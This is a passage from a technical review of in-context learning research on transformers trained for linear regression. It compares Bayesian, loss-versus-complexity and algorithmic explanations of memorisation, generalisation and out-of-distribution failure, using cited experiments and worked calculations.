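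With M fixed, a transformer can therefore memorise or generalise depending on which vectors are in the pool. The ordinary pool also lacked the symmetry of the other two, so the cleanest comparison is between the two symmetric pools, which supports the same conclusion. Turnbull and Simon conclude that generalisation depends on how Gaussian the training tasks are. Random pools become more Gaussian as they grow, which would explain why M predicted the outcome so well in the earlier experiments.

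## Whether ridge-like behaviour counts against Bayesian inference

Raventós and colleagues conclude from the shift towards ridge that Bayesian inference on the training distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning. A Bayesian who knew that the prompts came from M vectors would use those vectors as the prior. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the Gaussian prior behind ridge is also legitimate, and that a learner that prefers simple solutions may have good reason to adopt it. The two groups agree about the network's outputs but disagree about which prior a Bayesian in its position ought to hold.

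### Whether the Bayesian reply can be refuted

The claim that a ridge-like network is Bayesian under some prior has some content even if one picks the prior after seeing the predictions, because a single prior has to account for every prompt. When the noise is Gaussian with known variance, the posterior means for all possible answers determine the prior uniquely, so only the Gaussian prior fits a network that matches ridge everywhere. Some predictors fit no single prior. For example, gradient descent stopped after a fixed number of steps implies a prior that changes with the inputs.

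Still, a prior chosen to fit the outputs only redescribes them. If the network had memorised the M training vectors, we could have used the same reasoning to call those vectors its prior. The reply explains the outputs only if we can predict a network's prior from facts such as the size of the pool and the length of training.

A preference for simplicity is not enough to explain the ridge-like behaviour, as a rough calculation shows. The main set-up of Raventós and colleagues has eight dimensions, noise variance 0.25 and a pool of 2¹⁵ vectors. A Bayesian could compare the hypothesis that each prompt has a new Gaussian vector with the hypothesis that all prompts draw their vectors from this pool. A typical prompt of 16 pairs is about e⁵ times more probable under the pool hypothesis. Writing the pool down at 16 bits per number takes 4.2 million bits, so a preference for short descriptions lowers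 that hypothesis's prior probability by a factor of about e to the power 2.9 million. The data outweigh this penalty after about 580,000 prompts, but the network trained on 128 million and still behaved like ridge.

Ridge-like behaviour counts against one Bayesian claim, that training weighs simplicity against evidence as efficiently as Bayes's rule would. The Bayesian reply holds only if networks learn much less from each prompt than an ideal Bayesian would. Wurgaft and colleagues make this assumption and state it as an equation that data could contradict.

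### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues model a transformer's prediction as a weighted average,

prediction = p × memorising prediction + (1 − p) × generalising prediction

where p depends on the number of tasks M and the number of training steps N. They treat p as a posterior probability, as if training were a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. By Bayes's rule, the log-odds of memorising are

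η = log(p/(1 − p)) = difference in log-likelihood + difference in log-prior

The log-likelihood that a predictor assigns to n training sequences is −n times its average loss. The memorising predictor's log-likelihood therefore exceeds the generalising predictor's by nΔL, where ΔL is the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. ΔL is positive because the memorising predictor is optimal on those tasks.

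For the second difference they use a prior from algorithmic information theory, in which a predictor's probability falls with the length K of the shortest program that computes it. They set the prior proportional to 2^(−K^β), where the exponent β allows for the possibility that long programs are easier or harder for a transformer than for a computer. Nobody can compute K exactly, so they compress the Python code for each predictor together with any data it needs, and use the size of the smallest file that four compression programs produce. The memorising predictor must store its training vectors, so its file grows with M, whereas the code for ridge stays the same.

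The last step replaces n with an effective number of samples. A network's loss typically approaches its final value like A/N^α, with ever smaller gains from further training. Adding up these excess losses over N steps gives a total proportional to N^(1−α), so they set n = γN^(1−α). The result is

η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β)

The argument for γ is loose. The paper obtains the effective sample size by dividing the summed excess loss by the predictor's own loss. Doing this separately for each predictor would cancel the two losses and make the first term vanish. The equation needs a single γ for both predictors, which is best treated as an assumption.

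Fitting the equation to data means choosing three numbers:

- **α** sets how quickly the returns from further training diminish.
- **β** sets how heavily a longer program counts against a predictor.
- **γ** sets the overall strength of the evidence.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the average is close to ridge. As N grows, the loss term overtakes the complexity term and p rises towards 1. A larger pool delays this because it lengthens the memorising program and shrinks ΔL.

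### How well the equation fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the equation on linear regression, an urn task and a classification task. In the urn task, the prompt is a series of balls drawn from one urn, and the network predicts the type of the next ball. The memorising predictor averages over the urns used in training, while the generalising one counts the balls of each type in the prompt and adds one to each count. In the classification task, the prompt lists noisy items with labels and ends with another noisy copy of one of them. The memorising predictor uses the label from training, while the generalising one copies the label from similar items in the prompt.

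They trained networks on 11 pool sizes, from 4 to 4,096 tasks, and repeated this for 72 combinations of task, dimension, prompt length and network width. They fitted the three numbers on 80% of the conditions and held out the rest.

| Task | Agreement with the transformer's predictions | Correlation of p with the relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.97 (R²) | 0.99 |
| Classification | 0.92 (rate of agreement) | 0.98 |
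| Urns | 0.97 (rank correlation) | 0.99 |

The relative distance again runs from 0 (generalising) to 1 (memorising). Wurgaft and colleagues describe the fit as almost perfect on held-out conditions too, but the figures in the table average over both fitted and held-out conditions. The held-out conditions also come from the same grid of pool sizes and training times, so they are an easier test than a new architecture or a much longer run would be. All three numbers were necessary. With α removed, the equation predicted memorising far too early, consistent with the calculation above for an efficient Bayesian.

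The complexity measure failed only in the three 16-dimensional classification settings, where networks with small pools memorised even though the two predictors had similar file sizes and losses. Wurgaft and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the generalising predictor's file size by five in those settings alone. File size is therefore an imperfect guide to which predictors are simple for a transformer, and the account is harder to refute if researchers can adjust the measure after it fails.

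The fit also does not show that a network contains two predictors, because it does not use the network's weights. Wurgaft and colleagues do not explain how a transformer would store or combine two predictors. If the fitted p is 0.3, the network might compute both predictions and take a weighted average. It could equally run one computation that has moved 30% of the way from ridge to memorising. The outputs would be the same in both cases.

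The averaging also differs from ordinary Bayesian averaging because p does not depend on the prompt. A Bayesian who was unsure whether a prompt came from a pool of 256 vectors or from the full Gaussian would learn a lot from the prompt. In eight dimensions with noise variance 0.25, 16 pairs generated from a pool vector typically favour the pool by a factor of nearly 20,000. Even a Bayesian who gave the pool a prior probability of 0.1 would then predict almost exactly like the memorising predictor, and would switch to ridge on most new tasks, whereas the equation keeps p at 0.1 in both cases.

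Transformers can learn to make this kind of update. In *In-Context Occam's Razor*, Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) trained them on mixtures of simple and complex tasks, including linear regression. When a prompt fitted both kinds, the models favoured the simpler one. The researchers explain this by Bayes's rule, because a complex hypothesis spreads its probability over more possible answers. For example, suppose the simple hypothesis fixes w₂ at 0, the complex one gives w₂ a standard Gaussian prior, and the noise variance is 0.25. A pair with x = (0, 1) and y = 0 is then 2.24 times as probable under the simple hypothesis.

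By this standard, the pool is the simpler hypothesis for a prompt that comes from it, since it allows only M vectors, but it is the more complex one by program length. "Preference for simplicity" therefore covers two tendencies that conflict here, and only the preference for shorter programs favours ridge.

### The time to memorise and the effect of width

Setting η to zero gives the training time N* at which the two predictors have equal weight:

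N* = [ ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β) / (γΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

The exponent is greater than 1, so N* can rise steeply. With α = 0.5, for example, if a larger pool doubles the complexity gap and cuts the loss gap by a fifth, it takes 6.25 times as long to memorise. Wurgaft and colleagues predicted that N* would grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and found this in the urn task. In the two longest runs, the networks took even longer than predicted. Other networks, trained at a constant learning rate, levelled off partway between the two predictors, which the equation does not allow.

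Two sets of regression results mark when a model starts to leave ridge, whereas N* marks the halfway point. Raventós and colleagues found that the step at which a model came closest to ridge grew only as M^0.47. In the experiments of Carroll and colleagues, the step with the lowest loss on new tasks rose from 2,570 for 16 training tasks to 14,700 for 128, a factor of 5.7 for eight times as many tasks. Although these results appear to conflict with the pattern for N*, both patterns can hold if models move away from ridge more slowly as pools grow.

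Wider feed-forward networks memorised more. Wurgaft and colleagues model this with a β that fell exponentially as width increased, and they suggest that larger models penalise complexity less. Because they fitted β after training at each width, the fit describes the effect but does not predict it. A limit on how much a narrow network can store would produce much the same pattern.

### Transient generalisation

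Transient generalisation occurs when a network starts to generalise and later stops. Panwar and colleagues called it forgetting when they saw it in regression, and speculated that a preference for simplicity caused it. Such a preference could explain why ridge appears first but not why it later disappears. Carroll and colleagues propose a trade-off that shifts during training.

In their two-layer transformers, with pools of 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the memorising predictor. With six or eight tasks the loss dipped only partially, and with 182 or 256 it rose only partially after the dip. With larger pools, it stayed at the ridge level. Aswadi and colleagues have since also found transience in the posteriors recovered from their models.

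Carroll and colleagues recorded the predictions of every saved version of every network on the same 512 prompts, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the predictions vary most. The second direction separated ridge from the memorising predictor, though they had supplied neither to the analysis. Networks with small pools moved straight towards memorising, while the paths of those with larger pools bent further towards ridge on the way. Principal component analysis produces smooth curves even from random drift, but Carroll and colleagues trust these ones because they agree with the rise and fall of the loss on new tasks.

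Their explanation applies Bayes's rule to the network's weights. Imagine a posterior over all possible weight settings after n training samples. According to singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models with many redundant parameters, the posterior probability of the region around a solution is roughly

exp( −nL − C log n )

Here L is the solution's average loss and C is its local learning coefficient, which measures complexity. Loss is weighted by n and complexity only by log n, so the posterior can favour a simpler solution at first and switch to a more complex one with lower loss as n grows. If memorising lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises C by 20, the posterior favours ridge until n reaches about 19,800. If a larger pool halves the loss advantage and doubles the gap in C, the switch comes at about 91,400.

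The local learning coefficient depends on how much room there is around a solution. In a redundant network, many changes to the weights leave the loss almost unchanged. A solution with many such directions occupies a large region and has a low C. To estimate it, Carroll and colleagues let the trained weights wander randomly, with a pull towards low loss and a weak pull back to the starting point. They then measured how far the loss rose on average:

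C ≈ s × (average loss while wandering − loss at the start)

where s sets how strongly low loss attracts the weights (they used s = 30). In a simple bowl, each direction in which the loss curves upwards raises the average by 1/(2s) and so adds ½ to C, while a flat direction adds nothing. C is thus half the number of parameters that matter, when the others have no effect at all.

The estimates partly fit the explanation. Among fully trained networks that memorised, C rose with the number of tasks and passed ridge's value at about the pool size where transience began. The loss advantage of memorising shrank as pools grew, as the theory requires. But above 32 tasks C stopped rising, although a network that stores more vectors ought to need more of its parameters. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only approximate the memorising predictor. No network memorised large pools, so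 the C of a memorising solution is unknown in the very cases where its complexity should keep networks at ridge.

They also estimated C throughout training. With some fairly small pools, C jumped when the network began to move away from ridge, as expected if it was moving to a more complex solution. With pools closer to the boundary, the jump was weak or absent, possibly because C was falling in all the networks by then.

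Taken literally, this theory implies that every network should memorise, since any loss advantage eventually outweighs log n. Carroll and colleagues therefore suggest the term "non-Bayesian pre-training" instead for cases where networks stay at ridge. On this view, the network may use the prompt in a perfectly Bayesian way, while gradient-based training departs from Bayes's rule.

### An exact theory for linear attention

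In one simplified model, generalisation arises without competition between solutions. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, studied a single linear-attention layer with a few of its weights fixed at zero. Its prediction is then linear in the remaining weights, so training it on a fixed set of prompts is a regression problem with an exact solution. They calculated that solution's error for very large dimensions d, with the number of tasks M and the prompt length growing in proportion to d, and the number of training prompts in proportion to d². Some steps are heuristic, but simulations agree with the result.

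Their measure of memorising is the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. With long prompts, plentiful training data and no noise, it comes to

1 − M/d if M is below d, and 0 if M is above d

in units where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The reason is geometric. M random vectors with M below d span only part of the space, and a new vector has on average a fraction 1 − M/d of its squared length outside that part. Training gives the layer no information about those directions. Once the vectors span the whole space, the rule that works for them works for every other vector too, and the gap closes. With shorter prompts it closes more gradually, in proportion to d/M. The memorising predictor, by contrast, needs a number of tasks exponential in d to do well on new ones.

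This layer generalises even though training minimises its loss exactly. It cannot compute the exponential weights in the memorising predictor, and the best rule it can implement for the training tasks also works on new ones. Ridge-like behaviour in such a model comes from the architecture and is not evidence of a preference for one prior over another.

Lu and colleagues checked the result on a transformer with two blocks of softmax attention and feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap again depended on M/d, and it approached zero somewhat before M reached d. The proportional scaling agrees with the results of Raventós and colleagues, whose threshold doubled when the dimension doubled. But their threshold was much higher. In eight dimensions, it was above 2¹⁴ tasks for their main model, or 2,048 per dimension. Lu and colleagues used far less data, training on 10d² prompts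 (4,000 in 20 dimensions) and repeating them many times. Their theory explains how a network can begin to generalise from a few tasks, but not why a deeper network that is trained on millions of prompts and able to memorise still doesn't memorise.

### Which observations separate the explanations

For deeper networks, three explanations remain: a preference for simplicity that works like a prior, regularisation (a lasting pressure towards simple solutions during training), and limited capacity. They differ most clearly in the predicted effect of further training. A Bayesian prior enters the calculation only once, so more evidence must eventually outweigh it. Weight decay applies at every step and does not weaken, so it can keep a network at the ridge solution indefinitely. A network too small to memorise will also stay there.

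Raventós and colleagues trained their small model four times as long, and its threshold did not move. This favours a permanent obstacle, but not decisively, because in Wurgaft and colleagues' equation, quadrupling the steps multiplies the evidence by 2 if α is 0.5 and by only 1.15 if α is 0.9. A fair test would fix α from small pools and then predict how long a network with a larger pool takes to switch to memorising in the same set-up. The urn experiments come closest to this test, and their networks with 256 and 512 urns did eventually switch.

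The evidence on regularisation is also incomplete. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, so an explicit penalty can move it. But a boundary can appear without one, since Carroll and colleagues found a boundary when training without weight decay. Any remaining regularisation would have to come from the training process itself, and neither group measured it directly.

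Capacity clearly plays some part. In the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, wider networks memorised more, and in those of Carroll and colleagues, smaller networks had slightly lower boundaries. But storage space alone is unlikely to be the limit. A pool of 256 tasks in eight dimensions consists of 2,048 numbers, and the networks of Carroll and colleagues had 2.65 million parameters. Even 2¹⁵ tasks come to about 262,000 numbers, while the main model of Raventós and colleagues had roughly 1.6 million weights in its layers, and its threshold did not rise with extra width. If capacity is the obstacle, the difficulty is probably comparing a prompt with thousands of stored vectors within a few layers.

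The loss-and-complexity equation also leaves out the shape of the pool. Two pools can have the same size, mean and covariance even if one is further from Gaussian. Ridge's average loss would be the same on both, because its expected error is quadratic in w. The memorising predictor's loss and the compressed size of the pools should be similar too, so the equation predicts nearly the same time to memorise. Yet the shape of a pool can affect whether a network memorises, as the previous section described. To allow for this, the equation would need a measure of how easily training can detect that a pool is not Gaussian, which neither the number of tasks nor program length provides.

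## Whether the learned procedure holds on unfamiliar inputs

OLS recovers the weight vector from any noiseless prompt whose inputs span the space, whatever distribution the inputs and weights came from. A transformer that had learned OLS, or an iterative method that converges to it, should therefore also work on prompts unlike those it trained on. Garg and colleagues reported in 2022 that their model worked on several kinds of unfamiliar prompts. Since then, support has grown for the more sceptical view that trained models are approximators tied to their training data and don't run a textbook algorithm. Hill, Eyre and Creager argue for this view most directly in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* (2025).

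### Training on half of the space

Hill and colleagues trained 12-layer transformers on noiseless tasks with 20 dimensions and 40 examples. They split the 20-dimensional space into two random orthogonal subspaces, A and B, of ten dimensions each. One experiment restricted only the training inputs to A, and the other restricted only the training weight vectors to A. They tested each model on prompts from A, B and the full space.

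The results were much the same in both experiments. The models did well on A and badly on B and the full space, while OLS solved all three. When the researchers moved the test vectors gradually from A to B, the error rose gradually too. Training for two or three times as long made no appreciable difference.

The models also fell short of OLS on familiar prompts. They did about as well as OLS with fewer examples than dimensions, but with more, their error was several orders of magnitude higher. This rules out exact OLS but is weaker evidence against other regression rules, because on noiseless prompts only rounding limits the accuracy of OLS, and ridge regression also fell orders of magnitude short of it. The gap does pose a problem for the comparison with Newton's iteration. Fu and colleagues matched their transformer to 21 iterations, which would bring the error on a typical 40-example prompt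 down to rounding error, so their match can't extend to that level of precision.

Hill and colleagues draw the same lesson from both restrictions, but the restrictions have different implications for the debate between the Bayesian and algorithmic accounts.

### Unseen weight directions

If every training weight vector lies in A, the training prior gives zero probability to any vector with a component in B, so a Bayesian with this prior always estimates a vector in A. For example, if all the training vectors lie along the first axis, the Bayesian predicts 0 at the query (0, 1) whatever the examples are. In the earlier two-pair prompt, (1, 0) with y = 1 and (1, 1) with y = 0, only w = (1, −1) fits both pairs, so OLS predicts −1 at the same query.

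The same happens in 20 dimensions. If the true vector lies in B, the part of each input that lies in A carries no information about the answer, so to the Bayesian predictor the answers act as noise with a variance of about 10. The predictor must assume a little noise, or it would have no posterior. With 40 examples, its expected squared error is 10 × (1 + 10/29), or about 13.4, which is worse than the 10 that comes from always predicting zero. The Bayesian account therefore predicts failure on unseen weight directions.

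Other results from Hill and colleagues suggest that the models did use the restricted prior. They trained models on weight subspaces of 5, 10 and 15 dimensions, and on familiar prompts the error levelled off once the number of examples reached the dimension of the subspace. OLS in the full space needs 20 examples. After five, it would still have 75% of its initial error on the tasks that the model trained on the 5-dimensional subspace had nearly solved. The restricted prior also causes the model's failure on B.

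In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-2 model on kinds of function it had not seen in training. The model behaved as though it were using gradient descent to fit a function from its training family to the new examples.

### Unseen input directions

This explanation doesn't work when the restriction applies to the inputs. The weight vectors then come from the full Gaussian, and the posterior over w does not depend on how the inputs were distributed. A Bayesian with the training prior would therefore use the same formula on B and succeed. The models' failure contradicts both the claim that they learned ridge or OLS as a general procedure and the claim that they perform Bayesian inference about w on every prompt.

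Failure on unfamiliar inputs is consistent with the argument from the training loss. Any predictor that agrees with OLS on inputs in A, the subspace containing the training inputs, has the lowest possible training loss, even if it outputs nonsense elsewhere. The transformer reads each input through a learned linear map, and how this map treats unseen directions has little or no effect on the training loss. The later layers may therefore receive those directions in a form they can't use.

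A model could run a real algorithm and still fail this test. For example, a linear-attention layer could take an exact gradient step but compare inputs only along the directions in A. It would then match gradient descent on A and predict zero on B. Hill and colleagues partly anticipated this by comparing their model with OLS on inputs projected onto A. The two had different errors on prompts that mixed A and B, so the model was not simply ignoring B and running OLS on the rest. But a sound procedure that receives distorted inputs would also differ from that baseline. To test for such a procedure, one could retrain only the input map on the full space and keep the later layers frozen. If the model recovered, its later layers would contain a more general procedure than the original test revealed.

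### The spectral signature

Hill and colleagues also looked for signs of unfamiliar prompts inside the network. For each prompt, they collected the residual-stream vectors just before the readout, one for each input, into a matrix and computed its leading singular vectors, the directions that account for most of its size. The first two directions were almost the same for every familiar prompt but varied across prompts from B. They call the stable pair a spectral signature.

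The researchers computed reference directions from a pool of 20 familiar prompts and recorded how closely each new prompt's two directions matched these references. They fitted a Gaussian to these pairs of similarities for some prompts from A, then counted how many other prompts fell inside the Gaussian's 95% confidence region.

| Training inputs | Test prompts from A | Test prompts from B |
|---|---|---|
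| A only | 94% | 19% |
| Full space | 91% | 93% |

The second row is a useful control. B was familiar to that model, and the difference disappeared. Prompts that matched the reference directions more closely also had lower errors, so the signature could help detect prompts on which a model is unreliable.

It reveals less about how the model makes its predictions. The readout turns the final vector into a single number, so any network that predicts well must have final vectors that vary along the readout's direction. The first two singular vectors accounted for about 90% of the readout vector's squared length on familiar prompts, compared with 35% on prompts from B. A network that ran OLS and one that used some other good approximation could both show this pattern.

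### Larger answers and numerical precision

Changing the size of the weight vector tests the algorithmic account more directly. The predictions of OLS, ridge regression and any fixed schedule of gradient or Newton steps from zero are linear in the answers, so making every answer ten times larger multiplies their squared error by 100.

Liu and colleagues found a much larger increase in a 12-layer transformer trained on noiseless problems with 20 examples in five dimensions. When they made the regression weights ten times larger, the transformer's squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸, while gradient descent kept roughly the same precision. Even on familiar problems, their best transformers, with up to 64 layers, reached an error of about 10⁻⁸, nearly a million times that of gradient descent. An earlier version of the work, *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, had put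 the limit at 10⁻⁵.

Liu and colleagues trace part of the problem to multiplication. They prove that one single-headed layer of softmax attention cannot exactly square its inputs. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers and apply linear maps with errors below 10⁻⁸, but eight-layer ones reached only 10⁻⁶ on multiplication. Linear attention and gated convolutions can multiply exactly. When the researchers trained such networks to imitate a single gradient step and then applied them repeatedly, the error fell to about 10⁻¹³. One such network also lost 10,000 times less accuracy on unfamiliar targets. However, these networks learned from the steps of gradient descent, and the researchers did not get the same result by training on final answers alone, as in-context learning experiments do.

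In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) tested more than 30 transformers of up to 18 layers on straight lines, ax + b. They found that predictions stop growing at what they call boundary values. Models trained with a, b and x between −5 and 5 kept their predictions between about −30 and 30, the most extreme values possible in that training data. They conclude that the models do not run linear regression.

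In *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) extend this to polynomials of degree one to six and look for causes. The final normalisation layer caps the length of the vector that the readout receives, and therefore the size of the prediction. But a model trained without this layer failed in much the same way. When the researchers multiplied all the answers in a prompt by a large factor, both models' predictions grew by much less, so neither model's predictions were linear in the answers.

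Attention also concentrated on fewer tokens as the query moved away from the training range. In the first layer, the effective number of tokens fell to about 1.8. Spreading the attention more evenly did not fix the failure, even in models trained that way from the start, so this concentration is at most part of the cause.

Much of the failure follows from the training prior. These models were trained on coefficients between −1 and 1, and a Bayesian with that prior never estimates a coefficient outside this range. If the test coefficients are uniform over a wider range, from −σ to σ, then on long prompts the Bayesian would estimate every coefficient above 1 as roughly 1 and every coefficient below −1 as roughly −1. For straight lines, the remaining error is (1 − 1/σ)³ times the error from always predicting zero.

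| σ | Transformer | Bayesian with the training prior | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 13% | 0% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 0% |
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 73% | 0% |

The transformer generalised further than its training prior justifies, but not nearly as far as OLS. The prior does not explain all the results from 2024, because some of those models were trained on Gaussian coefficients, and a Gaussian prior doesn't rule out any value. When coefficients were ten times larger than in training, one such 12-layer model had an error of 73.5, compared with 199 for always predicting zero. But coefficients that large almost never occurred in training, so the training loss barely constrained the model's predictions for them.

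### When models generalise beyond the training tasks

Some models generalise to tasks that had zero probability in training. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, the training task vectors fill a cap on a sphere, and models succeed on the whole sphere once the cap extends about 120 degrees from its centre. The threshold was about 135 degrees when the answers were noisy, and varying the depth between two and ten layers had no observed effect. This is less extrapolation than the angle suggests, since a 120-degree cap covers three quarters of the sphere in three dimensions and about 94% in ten.

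A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap would still fail at the opposite pole. With negligible noise, its best estimate there is the nearest vector in the cap. If the cap extends 120 degrees, that vector is 60 degrees away, and for unit vectors the squared error is 1, the same as always predicting zero. The transformers had low errors at the opposite pole, so they had learned something more general than the posterior mean for their training prior. But models trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees did better than OLS on short prompts from the cap, so they used the narrower prior.

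The number of training tasks also mattered. Among 480 models, those trained on few tasks from a wide cap failed even on new tasks from that cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap succeeded only inside it. Only models trained on many tasks from a wide cap succeeded on the whole sphere.

Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning*, analyze one layer of linear attention theoretically. They compare training on weight vectors from a single subspace with training on an even mixture of two orthogonal subspaces. The test vectors come from a third subspace between those two, at an angle θ to the first. The best layer takes a gradient step and projects the result onto the span of the training vectors. On long prompts, training on the single subspace therefore leaves a fraction sin²θ of the initial error, which is 25% at 30 degrees, while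 training on the mixture leaves almost none at any angle, because its span contains the test vectors even though they never occurred in training. GPT-2-style models behaved similarly in their experiments.

Linear attention generalises here because it is too simple to represent the mixture. Its loss depends on the weight vectors only through their covariance, and the mixture has the same covariance as a distribution that fills the whole span. A Bayesian who knew that every vector lay in one of the two subspaces would not generalise this way.

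Kwon and colleagues suggest that apparent generalisation beyond the training data often occurs because the test vector lies in the span of the training vectors. This can't be the whole explanation, because even a 15-degree cap spans the entire space. Naim and colleagues also found a counterexample in their 2025 polynomial experiments, where they trained a model separately on constants and on lines through the origin, which together span all straight lines. On lines in general, the model's error was about 25% of the error from always predicting zero, compared with 0.002% after ordinary training.

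### Algorithms with a limited range

One reply to the sceptics is that a network can implement an algorithm approximately over a limited range. Zhao takes this position, describing in-context learning as algorithmic but saying that the algorithm it uses depends on the training distribution.

Akyürek and colleagues' hand-built transformer runs gradient descent, but it would collapse on large inputs because its GeLU-based multiplication is accurate only for small numbers. It gives 0.34 for 1 × 1 and 0.01 for 3 × 3. Shrinking the numbers before multiplying and scaling the product back up would help, but it would also enlarge any numerical errors. A network that collapses suddenly outside its training range may therefore still be running an algorithm, although Naim, Bolte and Asher argue that such a collapse shows it is not.

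The reply needs limits, because otherwise it could be used to explain away any failure. A lookup of stored tasks would fail in gaps in the training data, yet the models trained on caps and on mixtures of subspaces succeeded in such gaps. A local fit, which relies on the examples nearest the query, would have trouble extrapolating even on familiar tasks. In the straight-line experiments, averaging the three nearest examples gave an error of 0.03 on familiar prompts, while the 12-layer transformer's error rounded to zero. With coefficients ten times larger, outside the training range, the averaging rule's error was 4 and the transformer's was 73.5.

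Ruling out these two alternatives does not identify an algorithm. To do that, researchers would need to fit a procedure's constants on familiar prompts, then use them to predict errors on unfamiliar ones. For example, gradient descent with a fixed step size should fail first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, once the step size times the eigenvalue for that direction exceeds 2. Von Oswald and colleagues made comparisons of this kind for small linear-attention models, and their single layer followed gradient descent on several new input distributions. Hill and colleagues and both groups led by Naim mostly compared their softmax models with methods that have no range limit, such as OLS. Their results rule out general-purpose versions of those methods, but not versions that work only over a limited range.

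### Broader training data

Training on more varied prompts extends the range of inputs a model can handle. When Hill and colleagues trained a model on inputs of one scale, its error grew rapidly as the test inputs became larger or smaller. Training on inputs at one, two and three times the usual scale substantially reduced this growth in error. A single layer of linear attention can't benefit from varied training in this way, because its preconditioner is the same for every prompt.

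In the 2025 experiments with straight lines, Naim and colleagues widened the training ranges of both the inputs and the coefficients. The table gives the squared error for test inputs from −1 to 1 and coefficients from −σ to σ.

| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

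Compared with the model trained on the narrowest range, the models trained up to 5 and up to 10 did better on large coefficients and worse on small ones, while the model trained up to 100 did far worse on both. The 2024 paper had described this trade-off as a dilemma in which a model can be precise or general but not both. The training loss may explain most of it. Squared error measures absolute rather than relative mistakes, and the typical squared answer in training rises from 0.44 for the narrowest range to about 11 million for the widest. As a share of the typical squared answer in each model's training data, the errors at σ = 1 are 0.002%, 0.013%, 0.011% and 0.020%, from the narrowest range to the widest. By this measure, the model trained up to 100 was about as precise as the models trained up to 5 and up to 10, although it looks like a complete failure in absolute terms. Training on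 relative error would show whether the dilemma persists when small answers matter as much as large ones.

Researchers sometimes call a model "robust" because it does well on the same kind of unusual data it was trained on. In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found that transformers matched or beat OLS and ridge regression on several non-Gaussian distributions of weights, inputs and noise. When the weights came from an exponential distribution, which allows only positive values, the transformer beat both methods on prompts of up to about 30 examples. This fits the Bayesian account, because OLS and ridge don't use the fact that the weights are positive. But the models were trained and tested on the same kind of data, so the comparison does not show how they would handle an unfamiliar distribution.

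Theory also supports some robustness to changes in the mix of tasks. *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) splits a transformer's excess error into two parts, only one of which depends on how far the test tasks differ from the training prior. A larger network and more training datasets can make that part as small as desired. But more data of the same kind would not help with the prompts from B in the input experiment, because datasets drawn from A do not constrain what the network does on inputs from B.

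## What internal measurements and sampled continuations reveal

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing point predictions, which can't distinguish posteriors that have the same mean. In the earlier example from Aswadi and colleagues, a Gaussian prior and a spike-and-slab prior give the same posterior mean after the single pair x = (1, 1), y = 1. If there is almost no noise, the Gaussian posterior spreads along the line where the two weights sum to about 1, while the spike-and-slab posterior is concentrated around (1, 0) and (0, 1).

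### Sampling from the implicit posterior

A network that outputs a probability distribution for each answer can also generate answers. Predictive Monte Carlo, a method from Bayesian statistics that Aswadi and colleagues apply to transformers, uses this to recover the posterior implied by the network's outputs:

1. Draw a new input x and have the network compute its distribution for the answer.
2. Draw one answer from that distribution and add the pair to the prompt.
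3. Repeat until the sequence is long, then fit a weight vector to all the pairs by OLS.
4. Start again from the original prompt to get the next weight vector.

The fitted vectors are approximate samples from the network's implicit posterior. If the original prompt is empty, they are samples from its implicit prior.

Suppose a network has learned the spike-and-slab prior and the first new input is (1, −1). The network gives roughly equal probability to answers near 1 and near −1. If the sampled answer is 1, the two pairs together imply w = (1, 0), and later answers will agree with that vector. If it is −1, later answers will agree with (0, 1). Over many repetitions, the fits form two clusters, whereas a network with the Gaussian prior would produce fits scattered along the line.

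Aswadi and colleagues used two-layer transformers for their eight-dimensional tasks. The transformers assigned a probability to each of 256 intervals of the answer, since a network that outputs a single number can't be sampled. Each continuation added 56 pairs to a prompt of eight, reaching the sequence length used in training. Fitting 64 pairs with noise variance 0.25 leaves an error of about 0.07 in each weight, which is small compared with the distance between typical training vectors.

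With eight training tasks, samples from an empty prompt clustered near the training vectors, as they would under the memorising prior. Samples from a familiar prompt matched the memorising posterior, but this is a weak test of the posterior's shape. Eight pairs typically make the right vector more than e⁵⁰ times as likely as any of the other seven, so the posterior is almost a single point, and a network can match it just by picking the right vector. On a prompt from a new weight vector, the samples matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior.

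As the number of tasks rose from 1 to 65,536, both the mean predictions and the sampled posteriors shifted towards ridge, on familiar and unfamiliar prompts alike. The shift was less clear in the sampled priors, because a large pool of Gaussian vectors looks much like the full Gaussian. Sampling made more difference in the urn task, where, with prompts of 16 balls, the transition appeared in the sampled posteriors but not in the network's predictions.

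These results strengthen the output claim, which now covers the spread of the predictions as well as their mean. They don't test the posterior claim, because the method involves no measurements inside the network.

### When the samples can be trusted

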